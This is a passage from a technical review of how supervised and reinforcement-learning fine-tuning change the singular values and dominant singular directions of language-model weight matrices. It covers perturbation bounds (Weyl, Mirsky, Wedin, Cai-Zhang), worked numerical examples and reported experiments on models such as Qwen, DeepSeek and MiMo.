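The 2% for RL is almost exactly the chance level. An unstructured update would move the singular values by 2.6% of the displacement in this model's attention matrices, whose longer side is 1,536, and by 1.1% in its MLP matrices, whose longer side is 8,960. The average over the seven matrices in a layer is 1.9%. The list of singular values moved by about 0.01% of the norm of the weights. This follows from the update being small and pointing in no special direction, so it isn't evidence that RL protects the singular values. Zhu, Cong and colleagues also find no strong extra suppression of changes to the values in the ratio.

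Comparing weights only before and after training could miss a large change that later reversed. Qwen3-4B-Base was therefore measured every 10 steps of RL training, up to step 190. The movement stayed at about 1.6% of the displacement on average, and the energy ratio stayed close to 1.

The supervised figures are harder to explain by chance. Part of the 32% comes from the size of the update, since Qi and colleagues put the relative displacement of the same stage at 19%, and a random update of that size would already reach 9%. Update size doesn't explain the energy ratios of 89 and above. The two stages also started from different models, so Zhu, Cong and colleagues repeated the comparison on two public 14-billion-parameter models, both descended from Qwen2.5-14B. The energy ratio averaged 1.9 for the RL model and 873 for the supervised one. The training data, objectives and optimisers still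 differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate RL as the cause.

Rounding may also push the RL ratios towards 1. Many RL updates are about as small as the error from storing weights in bf16, and there is no reason to expect rounding errors to concentrate on the diagonal.

Not all RL runs have a diagonal share at chance level. Qi and colleagues measured how each update's energy divides between its diagonal part, its off-diagonal part and, for rectangular matrices, the part outside the base matrix's coordinates. In the RL stage of MiMo-7B, the diagonal part held only 0.5% of the energy. But the longer side of every matrix in that model is at least 4,096, so the share expected by chance is at most 0.024%, and the energy ratio (the measured share divided by the chance share) is at least about 20.

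The table below compares their measured shifts with the largest shifts Weyl's bound allows. The ceiling is the spectral norm of the update divided by the base matrix's largest singular value, which equals δ × √(stable rank of W ÷ stable rank of ΔW). This ceiling is a rough estimate, calculated from figures averaged over all the matrices in a model. The measured shift is the largest change in any singular value, as a percentage of the base matrix's largest singular value.

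| Training stage | Relative displacement | Ceiling on any shift | Largest measured shift | Diagonal share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SFT to RL | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% | below 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, base to SFT | 3.0% | 5.0% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| MiMo-7B, base to SFT | 18.9% | 12.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base to SFT | 24.8% | 20.3% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, base to SFT | 19.2% | 22.2% | 7.9% | 20.4% |
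| Klear-Reasoner-8B, base to SFT | 29.0% | 22.5% | 8.6% | 14.9% |

The first two stages moved the singular values by at most a twentieth of what the bound allows, and the last two moved them by more than a third. The last two are the only supervised runs of the eleven with more than about 1% of their update energy on the diagonal. Both models were trained on long reasoning traces.

### Uniform scaling, amplified top values and a cosine near 1

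Three papers report different effects of fine-tuning on singular values, mostly because they measure the change differently. One reports that fine-tuning multiplies them all by nearly the same factor, another that it amplifies the largest ones, and a third that it leaves the spectrum (the list of singular values) effectively unchanged.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, divided each singular value of a fine-tuned matrix by the base value of the same rank. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the average ratio over the top 90% of singular values was between 0.902 and 0.908 for all seven matrix types and hardly varied from layer to layer, so fine-tuning shrank nearly all of these values by about 10%. The ratios were nearly the same in the 7-billion-parameter version. Other instruction-tuned models barely changed, with ratios of about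 0.996 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.999 for Qwen2.5-14B. As a control, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining. Those ratios averaged 0.63 to 0.73 and varied much more, with standard deviations of up to 0.17.

In models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the attention output matrices grew by 36% to 41%, while the other six matrix types mostly stayed within 5% of their base size.

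He and Cao interpret the scaling as a change of temperature, the setting that makes a probability distribution flatter or sharper. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so multiplying the query and key matrices by 0.9 multiplies every score by 0.81 and spreads attention more evenly. The cause of the scaling is less clear. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, would produce a uniform factor. But with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.1, a 10% shrinkage would take about 100,000 steps, and decay cannot produce the growth in the output matrices.

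*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds that full fine-tuning mainly amplifies the top singular values and leaves the rest largely intact. Growth by the same percentage across all values can look like this on a plot of absolute changes. If every value grows by 10%, a singular value of 10 gains 1 and a singular value of 0.1 gains only 0.01, which is too small to see on the same axis. The finding conflicts with uniform growth only if the top values also grow by a larger percentage than the rest. It doesn't fit the Qwen2.5-Math instruction models, where the top values shrank.

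Qi and colleagues treat the singular values before and after training as two vectors and compute the cosine between them. It exceeded 0.9999 for every stage they studied. But multiplying a vector by a constant doesn't change its direction, so the cosine would be exactly 1 even if every singular value grew by 36%. They do notice that large diagonal updates amount to a nearly uniform change of scale, a kind of change the cosine doesn't measure.

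The cosine is also insensitive to non-uniform changes. Qi and colleagues report stable ranks between about 110 and 184 for the base matrices, so the largest singular value holds less than 1% of the energy, although they state that it dominates the cosine. In a matrix with a stable rank of 177, that value alone could change by almost 19% before the cosine fell below 0.9999.

Mirsky's bound guaranteed a high cosine for RL and DPO. For a relative displacement δ, the cosine can't be lower than √(1 − δ²). The largest displacement among the stages that followed SFT was 0.7%, so their cosines had to be at least 0.99997. The result is informative only for the large supervised updates. The 29% displacement of Klear-Reasoner-8B would have allowed a cosine as low as 0.957, but the measured value was 0.99993.

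Stable rank has the same limitation, because it is also unaffected by uniform scaling. Fine-tuning changed the average stable rank of the weights by at most 3.2% in any stage, even where the update had a stable rank of 382. The two bounds also imply that small updates change stable rank very little, which helps explain why Altaf's random update could ruin a model's accuracy and leave its effective rank almost unchanged.

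The three sets of measurements agree where they cover the same models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, He and Cao report changes of 2.8% to 4.9% in six matrix types and 35.5% in the attention output matrices. The average over the seven types is 7.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Qi and colleagues report that the largest shift per matrix in this model averages 7.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Their average combines small changes in most matrices with a very large change in one type.

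The updates to the output matrices were also mostly rescaling in the 14-billion-parameter comparison. If every singular value of a matrix changes by the same percentage, the list of singular values moves by that percentage of the matrix's norm. He and Cao report a factor of 1.395 for the output matrices of the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, which implies a movement of about 0.4. Zhu, Cong and colleagues measured about 0.4 for those matrices in their distilled model and about 0.01 for most other types. The energy ratio for the output matrices was 4,810, and the maximum for a square matrix of that size is 5,120, so about 94% of the energy in those updates went into rescaling.

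### Whether the changed values matter

To test whether a fine-tuned model needs its new singular values, researchers have replaced the values after training or held them fixed during training.

He and Cao kept each fine-tuned model's singular directions and replaced its singular values with the base model's values, multiplied by one rounded factor per matrix type. The factor was 0.9 or 1.0 for most types and 1.4 for the output matrices of the reasoning models. On GSM8K, the scores of the four instruction-tuned models changed by at most 0.5 points. Some other scores fell. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct dropped from 30.4 to 26.0 on GPQA. When they instead used singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was pretrained differently, accuracy dropped to zero on every test. The model therefore depends heavily on the base model's singular values, and one factor per matrix type accounts for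 most of the change that fine-tuning made to them.

The four distilled reasoning models improved by 7 to 10 points on GSM8K after the replacement. He and Cao suggest that the replacement removed noise. A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer probably contributed, since it could cut off the original models' long answers, and the replacement shortened the GSM8K answers of three of the four models. The Llama model improved even though its answers became slightly longer, so the limit isn't the whole explanation.

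Zhu, Cong and colleagues did a similar replacement on the 1.5-billion-parameter RL model, restoring its exact singular values from before RL. Most of the gains from RL survived. This is fairly weak evidence because the singular values had moved by only 3% of the displacement. The replacement therefore removed about 0.1% of the update's energy, and removing almost any 0.1% of an update would probably do little harm.

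Their training experiments are more informative. They write each matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular directions and Σ holds the base singular values, and they train only U and V. After each step, they replace U and V with the nearest matrices that have perpendicular columns of length one, so the singular values never change. They trained two Qwen3 base models with RL on mathematics problems for 400 steps and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

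| Model | Before RL | AdamW, best of several learning rates | Fixed singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 13.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.6 | 44.8 | 47.0 |

AdamW is the variant of Adam that most developers use. The fixed-value method ran at a single learning rate, so tuning gave it no advantage in the comparison. These results correct an earlier version of the paper, which accidentally applied an extra learning-rate adjustment to the new method but not to AdamW.

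In a further run on the smaller model, training the singular values as well gave an accuracy of 29.6, compared with 29.4 when they were fixed, and changed the values by only 0.0065%. Training only the singular values, with the directions frozen, gave limited improvement, but this comparison is uneven because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has only 4,096 singular values and 16.8 million entries.

Keeping the singular values fixed didn't hurt these models' performance, but it may not be what improved them. Pion, another optimiser that preserves singular values, did worse than the best AdamW run at both sizes, so the gain may come from how the new method takes its steps. All of these runs used RL, where ordinary training hardly changes the singular values, so they don't establish that supervised training could also work without changing them.

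Qi and colleagues tested supervised and RL updates together. For each training stage, they removed the diagonal part of the update to every matrix, which to first order undoes the change in the singular values, and measured the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The full update had raised this average by at least one point in 25 stages. In 24 of those, removing the diagonal part left the average within 4.3 points of the full model's.

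Staying within 4.3 points is a loose standard when the gain was small. The RL stage that turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero raised the average from 35.8 to 42.1. Removing the diagonal part of the update, which held less than 0.1% of its energy, lowered the average to 38.6, a loss of more than half the gain. But Qi and colleagues put the noise in these comparisons at about 3 points in either direction, so this loss may not be real.

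They also checked whether the diagonal part was harmless only because it was small. For the two updates with a large diagonal part, they instead removed a random component of the same size and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Supervised update | Full update | Diagonal part removed | Random part of equal size removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | 60.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.2 | 28.9 | 44.2 |

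For Klear-Reasoner-8B, the diagonal part was much less important than its size suggested. It held 15% of the energy, and removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing the random part lowered it by 15.2. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the one exception among the 25. Removing its diagonal part lowered its score by 20.3 points to 28.9, below the base model's 31.3. The altered model often got stuck in loops of self-correction, and its average use of "Wait" rose from 46 to 172 times per answer.

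He and Cao reset the singular values of six of this model's seven matrix types to their base values and set those of the attention output matrices to 1.4 times their base values. The model's scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose by 7 and 9 points. Removing the diagonal part of the update removes this amplification along with every other change on the diagonal. The two experiments used different benchmarks and altered the weights in slightly different ways, but the most likely explanation is that this model needs its attention outputs to be about 40% stronger and doesn't need the finer changes to individual singular values. The later RL stages that started from this model kept the amplified values almost exactly, and removing the diagonal part of those RL updates didn't lower their scores.

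## How far a layer can move before its dominant directions turn

How far a dominant direction turns depends on the size of the update, where its entries lie, and the spectral gap. In a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.98, an update of 1% of the matrix's norm can replace the top direction completely, but some updates larger than the matrix leave its top direction unchanged.

### The first-order formula

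Take the coordinates in which W is diagonal, and write eᵢⱼ for the update's entry in row i and column j. Suppose the update tilts the output direction u₁ towards u₂ by a small amount x, and the input direction v₁ towards v₂ by a small amount y. Small tilts are angles in radians, so 0.1 means about 5.7°. The new directions must still satisfy W′v₁′ = σ₁′u₁′, as well as the matching equation for the transposed matrix. Comparing the parts along the second axis, and ignoring products of small quantities, gives two equations:

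σ₂y + e₂₁ = σ₁x

σ₂x + e₁₂ = σ₁y

Their solution is

x = (σ₁e₂₁ + σ₂e₁₂) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

y = (σ₁e₁₂ + σ₂e₂₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

The same formula, with the indices changed, gives the tilt of any singular direction towards any other. If W is rectangular, part of the update may fall outside these coordinates, and that part adds a tilt equal to its size divided by σ₁.

Okša (2007), in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors*, derived these expressions to correct a 2001 textbook by G. W. Stewart, which had minus signs where the plus signs belong. The error is large when singular values are close. If e₁₂ and e₂₁ both equal e, the correct tilt is e/(σ₁ − σ₂), while the textbook's version gives e/(σ₁ + σ₂). For singular values of 1 and 0.98, the textbook's tilt is 99 times too small.

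The formula also separates two kinds of turning. Equal entries turn the input and output directions together, by e/(σ₁ − σ₂) each. Opposite entries (e₂₁ = e, e₁₂ = −e) turn them apart, by only e/(σ₁ + σ₂) each. On diag(1, 0.98) with e = 0.01, both updates have a displacement of 0.014. The equal entries turn both directions by 22.5°, and the opposite entries turn each of them by 0.3°. (At 22.5° the formula is already inaccurate. It gives 0.5 radians, or 29°.)

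For the running example, diag(1, 0.5, 0.4), the concentrated update puts 0.12 in row 3, column 1. The formula gives a tilt of 0.12/0.84 = 0.143 radians (8.2°) for the top output direction and 0.4 × 0.12/0.84 = 0.057 radians (3.3°) for the top input direction. The exact angles are 8.1° and 3.2°.

### Wedin's theorem

The first-order formula is an approximation. Wedin's theorem gives a guarantee, and a version for a single direction is easy to prove.

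Let s be the spectral norm of the update. Take one of the k dominant pairs, uᵢ and vᵢ. Let x now be the sine of the angle between uᵢ and the new dominant output subspace, and let y be the same quantity on the input side. Since W = W′ − ΔW and Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ,

σᵢuᵢ = W′vᵢ − ΔWvᵢ

Keep only the part of each term that lies outside the new dominant output subspace. On the left, its length is σᵢx. In the first term on the right, W′ acts on the part of vᵢ outside the new dominant input subspace, which has length y, and stretches it by at most σ′ₖ₊₁, the (k+1)-th singular value of W′. The last term has length at most s. So σᵢx ≤ σ′ₖ₊₁y + s, and the transposed matrix gives σᵢy ≤ σ′ₖ₊₁x + s. If z is the larger of x and y, then z ≤ s/(σᵢ − σ′ₖ₊₁). By Weyl's inequality, σ′ₖ₊₁ is at most σₖ₊₁ + s, so

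z ≤ s / (σᵢ − σₖ₊₁ − s)

whenever the denominator is positive.

Running the argument on all k dominant directions at once gives Wedin's theorem for the whole subspace. The weakest dominant direction then sets the denominator, so σᵢ becomes σₖ. In the form that Chen and colleagues prove, the condition is that s is smaller than the spectral gap. The sine of the largest principal angle, on either side, is then at most

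max(‖ΔWᵀU‖₂, ‖ΔWV‖₂) / (gap − s)

where the columns of U and V are the old dominant output and input directions. The numerator counts only the part of the update that touches those directions, and it never exceeds s. If the numerator equals s, the bound is below 1 only when s is less than half the gap. At half the gap it allows a turn of 90°, which is no restriction at all. For updates below about 29% of the gap, a simpler form holds: the sine is at most √2 × s/gap.

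For the running example with k = 1, the gap is 0.5 and the concentrated update has a spectral norm of 0.12. The bound is 0.12/0.38 = 0.316, or 18.4°, more than twice the actual turn of 8.1°. With k = 2, the gap is 0.1, smaller than the update's norm, so the theorem gives no guarantee, but the plane of the top two directions still turns by 8.1°. When Wedin's condition fails, a large turn is possible but may not have happened.

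### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

Chen and colleagues use a two-by-two example to show how sensitive a single direction can be. The top direction of the matrix diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε) lies along the first axis. An update of spectral norm √2 × ε turns it into a matrix with 1 in both diagonal entries and ε in both off-diagonal entries. The new top direction lies halfway between the two axes, a turn of 45° however small ε is.

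Now let ε = 0.01 and add a third singular value of 0.4, which the update does not change. The top two directions each turn by 45° within the plane they span, so the plane itself does not move. The gap between the second and third singular values is wide, 0.99 − 0.4 = 0.59, so by Wedin's theorem no update with this spectral norm can turn the plane by more than 1.4°.

The first-order formula shows the same pattern for any k. Tilting one dominant direction towards another leaves the dominant subspace unchanged. The subspace moves only when a dominant direction tilts towards one below the cut, and the smallest denominator for such a tilt is σₖ² − σₖ₊₁². The subspace's stability therefore depends heavily on k. For the same matrix and update, the subspace can be stable if the cut falls between two clusters of singular values but unstable if it falls in the middle of a cluster.

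### The smallest update that replaces a dominant direction

Wedin's theorem limits how far the dominant directions can turn under an update of a given spectral norm. A related question is how small a displacement could replace a dominant direction completely, so that the new dominant subspace contains a direction v′ perpendicular to the entire old subspace.

The old and new subspaces have the same dimension, so some direction v in the old one must then be perpendicular to the whole of the new one. W stretches v by at least σₖ and v′ by at most σₖ₊₁. In W′ the order is reversed, and v′ stretches at least as much as v. The update has to make up the difference by weakening v by some amount p and strengthening v′ by some amount q, where p + q is at least the gap. Since v and v′ are perpendicular, the squared displacement is at least p² + q², and the cheapest split is p = q. Therefore

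displacement ≥ gap/√2

An update that replaces a dominant direction can be arbitrarily close to this limit in size. Setting σₖ and σₖ₊₁ to their average moves the matrix by exactly gap/√2 and produces a tie, and any further change the same way ranks the (k+1)th direction above the kth. For diag(1, 0.5, 0.4) with k = 1, the tie is diag(0.75, 0.75, 0.4), at a displacement of 0.5/√2 = 0.354, or 30% of the matrix's norm. For diag(1, 0.98), the displacement is 0.02/√2 = 0.014, or 1% of the norm.

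The smallest update that can turn a dominant direction by 90° weakens it and strengthens another by equal amounts, so its spectral norm needs to be only just above half the gap. The factor of one half in Wedin's theorem therefore cannot be improved. An update that changes only one of the two singular values must change it by the whole gap, which is 0.5 in the running example.

By the same argument, the strongest directions are harder to remove from the top k than those near the cut. An update needs a displacement of at least (σᵢ − σₖ₊₁)/√2 to push the i-th direction entirely out of the top k. With k = 100, for example, a tiny displacement might swap the 100th direction with the 101st, while removing the first direction would take a far larger one.

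### Large updates that turn nothing

At the other extreme, some updates don't act on the dominant directions at all. In this case, ΔW maps every dominant input direction to zero, and its outputs are orthogonal to every dominant output direction. W′ is then the sum of the dominant part of W, which is unchanged, and the remainder of W plus ΔW, which acts only on the other directions. The dominant directions of W are still exact singular directions of W′, with the same singular values, and they remain the top k as long as the spectral norm of the changed remainder is below σₖ.

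That leaves a lot of room. The remainder can move furthest by flipping the sign of each of its singular components and growing it to a strength of σₖ, so the displacement can approach

√( Σ_{i>k} (σₖ + σᵢ)² )

For the running example with k = 1, the limit is the matrix diag(1, −1, −1), which is √(1.5² + 1.4²) = 2.05 from W. That distance is 1.7 times the norm of W, and the top direction hasn't turned. This limit applies only if σ₁ stays at 1. If the dominant values can also grow, there is no limit, because multiplying W by any positive number leaves its singular directions unchanged.

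| Matrix and k | Gap | Smallest displacement that can replace a dominant direction | Limit for updates that turn none (dominant values fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0.5, 0.4), k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.354 (30% of the norm) | 2.05 (173%) |
| diag(1, 0.5, 0.4), k = 2 | 0.1 | 0.071 (6%) | 0.90 (76%) |
| diag(1, 0.98), k = 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 (1%) | 1.98 (141%) |

Relative displacement alone therefore can't show whether the dominant directions turned unless it is below the value in the third column. The two limits can differ by a factor of more than 100 for the same matrix.

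*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports a training experiment close to this construction. Before each training step, the method removes every part of the gradient that involves a protected set of top singular directions. After training, the subspace of the 256 strongest input directions had turned by 0.0000°, compared with 0.84° after ordinary SFT.

Most updates fall between the extremes, and Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, give bounds that handle them better than Wedin's. They split the update into four blocks, according to whether each part reads from dominant or other input directions and writes to dominant or other output directions. Two of the blocks don't turn the dominant subspace by themselves. One stays entirely among the dominant directions, and the other stays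 entirely among the rest. The turning comes from the two mixed blocks. Let a be the spectral norm of the block that sends dominant inputs to other outputs, and b that of the block that sends other inputs to dominant outputs. Then

sine on the output side ≤ (αa + βb) / (α² − β² − min(a², b²))

and the input side has the same bound with a and b exchanged. Here α is the smallest singular value of the updated dominant part, β is the largest singular value of the updated remainder, and the denominator must be positive. The numerator has the same form as in the first-order formula.

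For k = 1, the concentrated update to the running example has a = 0.12, b = 0, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The bounds are 0.12/0.75 = 0.16 on the output side and 0.08 on the input side, or 9.2° and 4.6°. The true angles are 8.1° and 3.2°, and Wedin's theorem gave 18.4° for both. For k = 2, where Wedin's theorem gave no guarantee, the bounds are 42° and 32°. These bounds are loose because they allow for an update that acts on the second direction, whereas this one acts on the first.

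Cai and Zhang also prove that their bounds are close to the best possible. For some matrices and updates, the true sine is at least 1/√10, or about a third, of the upper bound. When the condition on the denominator fails, the dominant subspace can turn by about 21° or more.

Separate bounds on how far the dominant directions turn on each side matter when a matrix is far from square. When a random update is added to a wide matrix with a few strong directions, the bound for each side grows with the square root of that side's length. In an MLP matrix with sides of 1,536 and 8,960, the bound for the longer side is about 2.4 times the bound for the shorter side.

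### Turning both sides together, or only one

If the singular values stay fixed and only the directions turn, the displacement depends on whether the input and output sides turn together. Ziran Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II*, work out the cost of each case. (This is a different group from the one that tracked the spectrum of LoRA updates during SFT and RL.)

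Let Q be a rotation, and apply it to both sides, so that diag(σ) = Σ becomes QΣQᵀ. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so the displacement ‖QΣQᵀ − Σ‖ equals ‖QΣ − ΣQ‖. The entry of QΣ − ΣQ in row a and column b is q_ab(σ_b − σ_a), where q_ab is the entry of Q. The squared displacement is therefore

Σ_ab q_ab² (σ_b − σ_a)²

Each term is the squared difference between two singular values, weighted by how much the rotation mixes their directions, so mixing directions with nearly equal singular values adds almost nothing to the sum.

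The matrix Σ = diag(1, 0.98) has Frobenius norm 1.400. If its input and output singular directions both turn by the same 30° rotation Q, the matrix becomes QΣQᵀ. The two off-diagonal entries of Q each have a square of 0.25, and the singular values differ by 0.02, so the squared displacement is 2 × 0.25 × 0.02² = 0.0002. The displacement is therefore 0.014, or 1% of the norm. If only the input directions turn by 30°, the matrix becomes ΣQᵀ, and the displacement is ‖Σ(Qᵀ − I)‖. Each row of Qᵀ − I has length 2 sin 15° = 0.518, so the displacement is 0.518 × 1.400 = 0.725, which is 51 times as large and more than half the norm.

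The first-order equations make the trade-off explicit for any pair of directions. Solving them for the entries that produce tilts of x and y, then adding the squares, gives a squared displacement of

½(σ₁ − σ₂)²(x + y)² + ½(σ₁ + σ₂)²(x − y)²

When the left and right singular vectors rotate, the rotation they share requires a weight change proportional to the gap between the two singular values involved, and the difference between their rotations requires a change proportional to the sum of those values.

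If e₁₂ and e₂₁ are unrelated random numbers, the shared turn is typically larger than the disagreement by a factor of (σ₁ + σ₂)/(σ₁ − σ₂). Even a random update therefore turns the input and output sides mostly together, at least among directions of similar strength. So seeing the two sides turn together in a fine-tuned model is not evidence that training coordinated them.

Ziran Liu and colleagues also prove that the two sides must stay close when the update is small. Let R be the rotation that takes the output side's turn to the input side's turn, so that R is the identity if the sides agree. If the singular values all change by the same factor c, then

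‖cΣ(Rᵀ − I)‖ ≤ displacement + cost of the common rotation

where the last term is the displacement if both sides had turned the way the output side did. The proof adds and subtracts that common rotation and applies the triangle inequality. To isolate R, they divide by cσ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value:

‖R − I‖ ≤ (displacement + cost of the common rotation) / (cσ_min)

For the 30° common rotation of diag(1, 0.98), both terms in the numerator are 0.014, and the bound is 0.029. Any other update with the same two numerator terms must keep the left and right dominant directions within about 1.2° of each other.

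The division by σ_min is the result's main weakness. For example, turning only the input side of the last two directions of diag(1, 0.001, 0.001) by 90° displaces the matrix by 0.002. A tiny update can therefore separate the two sides completely where singular values are small. The bound has to allow for this, so it is too large to be useful for a nearly singular layer. The inequality before the division is still useful because it weights each direction's disagreement by its singular value. For a dominant direction with σ₁ = 1, the distance between its turned input and output directions can't exceed the right-hand side, however small σ_min is.

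The inequality still requires the effect of the common rotation to be small, and a small displacement alone doesn't guarantee that. Ziran Liu and colleagues say they have not proved that LoRA or any other training method meets these conditions.

### Whether rotation is cheaper than changing singular values

Fine-tuning often leaves a matrix's singular values almost unchanged but visibly rotates its singular directions. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in an appendix to *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* that training tends to rotate the directions because this is easier than changing the singular values.

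They consider two matrices, W₁ and W₂, that act one after the other, and rotate the space between them. The matrices become W₁(I + ηA) and (I − ηA)W₂, where η is the size of one training step and A is an antisymmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A) that generates a small rotation. The two rotations cancel to first order, so the pair computes almost the same function. The squared displacement from the rotation is of order η². They estimate that changing the singular values directly gives a squared displacement of order η, and conclude that rotation is "two orders smaller".

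Changing a matrix's singular values by amounts of size η displaces it by order η, as does rotating its singular directions by an angle of size η. The squared displacement is therefore of order η² in both cases. At η = 10⁻⁴, that is about 10⁻⁸ times the squared norm of the matrix. The constants can also match. For example, increasing both singular values of diag(1, 0.98) by 1% gives a displacement of 0.0140, and so does rotating its input side by 0.01 radians.

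The appendix also cites weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖W‖² to the loss. A rotation leaves ‖W‖² unchanged, while growing every singular value by a fraction η raises it by about 2η‖W‖². But shrinking them by the same fraction lowers it by about the same amount, so weight decay favors shrinking the singular values rather than keeping them fixed.

The argument also doesn't show that the optimiser drifts along these paired rotations. If a paired rotation doesn't change what the layers compute, it doesn't change the loss either, so the gradient has no component in that direction and plain gradient descent won't move that way. Adam could drift along such a rotation because it rescales each entry separately. The cancellation also requires that there be nothing nonlinear between the two matrices. This holds for the value and output matrices within one attention head, but not for the up and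 down matrices in the MLP, which have an activation function between them.

The pattern that Jin and colleagues set out to explain can arise without a preference for rotation. As the previous section showed, only a tiny share of the entries in a large update matrix change the singular values to first order, so almost any small update will look like a rotation.

The mistake in the appendix doesn't undermine their experiments. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, a follow-up by the same group, still finds that restoring old directions changes a model's accuracy far more than restoring old singular values. It notes in its limitations section that this doesn't amount to "a complete causal theory".

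### Wedin's condition on real layers

Wedin's theorem would be useful for fine-tuning if the singular-value gaps in real weight matrices were wide enough. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tested this on LoRA updates. Before running any scans, they decided to make claims based on the theorem only if the update's spectral norm was below half the gap in at least 30% of layers. The norm was not below half the gap in any of their 9,840 layer scans.

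Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the narrow gaps between the top singular values, and a rough calculation supports their explanation. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values between zero and σ₁, so neighbouring values are on average 0.024% of σ₁ apart. Gaps near the top are usually wider, but the updates are also much larger than the average gap. The smallest update in the previous section's table of ceilings, from the RL stage of DeepSeek-Math-7B, has a spectral norm of about 0.6% of σ₁. For an update of that size, Wedin's theorem requires a gap of more than 1.2% of σ₁, or 50 times the average. Full fine-tuning probably also fails the condition for most cuts, although Xie and Alanwar tested only LoRA.

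The smallest displacement that can replace a dominant direction is tiny for the same reason. The base matrices that Qi and colleagues measured have an average stable rank of around 150, so their Frobenius norm is about 12 times σ₁. At an average gap, a displacement of 0.0014% of the norm could swap the directions on either side of the cut. The smallest training update they measured was 0.03% of the norm, and storing the weights in bf16 introduces an error of about 0.15%. Neither is likely to line up closely enough with the direction that causes a swap, but the update's size doesn't rule one out.

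The result could be better for a well-chosen k. Xie and Alanwar don't state which k they used in this test, though they used 16, 64 and 256 elsewhere. They found that some matrices have a few singular values far above the others. In the attention output matrices of OLMo 2, the largest value is 3.7 times the upper edge of the rest. Choosing k to include only these isolated values could leave a gap wide enough for the theorem.

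An update that fails Wedin's condition may still turn the directions only slightly, because the theorem covers the worst case, where the whole update acts on the most fragile pair of directions. A random update with a relative displacement of 1%, on a matrix with a stable rank of 150 and average gaps, has a spectral norm of about 0.37% of σ₁, some 30 times too large for the condition. But each of its 16.8 million entries is typically only 0.003% of σ₁. By the first-order formula, one of the stronger directions tilts by about 5° towards each of its nearest neighbours, and by about 9° in total. Most of that turning happens between directions of almost equal strength, so a dominant subspace with hundreds of directions would barely move on average. Trained updates are not random, and Turkoglu and colleagues found that they turned the dominant subspaces of image models much more than random updates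 of the same size did, so the true angles have to be measured.

On real layers, the single-direction bound derived earlier still limits how far the strongest directions can turn, because its denominator contains σᵢ − σₖ₊₁ rather than the gap at the cut. If σₖ₊₁ is half of σ₁, an update with a spectral norm of 0.6% of σ₁ can tilt the first direction out of the top-k subspace by at most 0.7°. The update from DeepSeek-Math-7B's SFT stage has a spectral norm of about 5% of σ₁, which gives a limit of 6.4°. For MiMo-7B's SFT stage, the norm is 12.9% and the limit is 20°. These figures use averages over whole models, so individual matrices will differ. The bound stops restricting anything once the update's spectral norm reaches a quarter of σ₁, a level that a concentrated LoRA update can reach.

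## How far the dominant directions turn in fine-tuned models

Few studies measure rotation the same way, and the measured angle for the same pair of matrices can be close to 0° or close to 90° depending on the method. The largest disagreements come from how researchers match the singular directions before fine-tuning with those after it.

### Matching directions by rank

The simplest method pairs the first singular direction before fine-tuning with the first one afterwards, the second with the second, and so on, then takes the cosine of the angle between each pair. A cosine of 1 means no turn, and 0 means a right angle. This works for a direction whose singular value is well separated from the others, but it exaggerates the rotation when singular values are close.

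Suppose an update changes diag(1, 0.98, 0.4) into diag(0.98, 1, 0.4), a displacement of 0.028, or 2% of the norm. The three axes are still the singular directions, but the first two have swapped ranks. Comparing directions of the same rank therefore gives cosines of 0, 0 and 1. The top two directions still span the same plane, so the principal angles between the old and new planes are both 0°.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues plotted rank-matched angles for RL and supervised runs. Under RL, the angles stayed small and varied smoothly with rank. Under supervised training, many pairs were nearly perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would be. The researchers use the plots only as a rough check, because matching by rank is unreliable when singular values are close.

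Differences in update size could explain much of that contrast. By the previous section's estimate, a random update of 1% of the norm tilts a strong direction by about 9°, mostly towards the directions closest to it in strength. RL updates are almost all smaller than 1%, while supervised updates are often 5% or more. Updates that large could leave wide angles between many rank-matched directions even if the dominant subspace barely moved.

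### Input and output directions turn together

For each weight matrix, He and Cao computed UᵀU′, which expresses the new output singular directions in terms of the old ones, and VᵀV′, which does the same for the input directions. The two products were nearly identical, so both sets of directions turned in nearly the same way. This held in all layers and all seven matrix types of four base models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each compared with an instruction-tuned version and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Six further pairs, three of them trained with RL, showed the same pattern. The comparison used every singular direction, and those with the largest singular values turned least.

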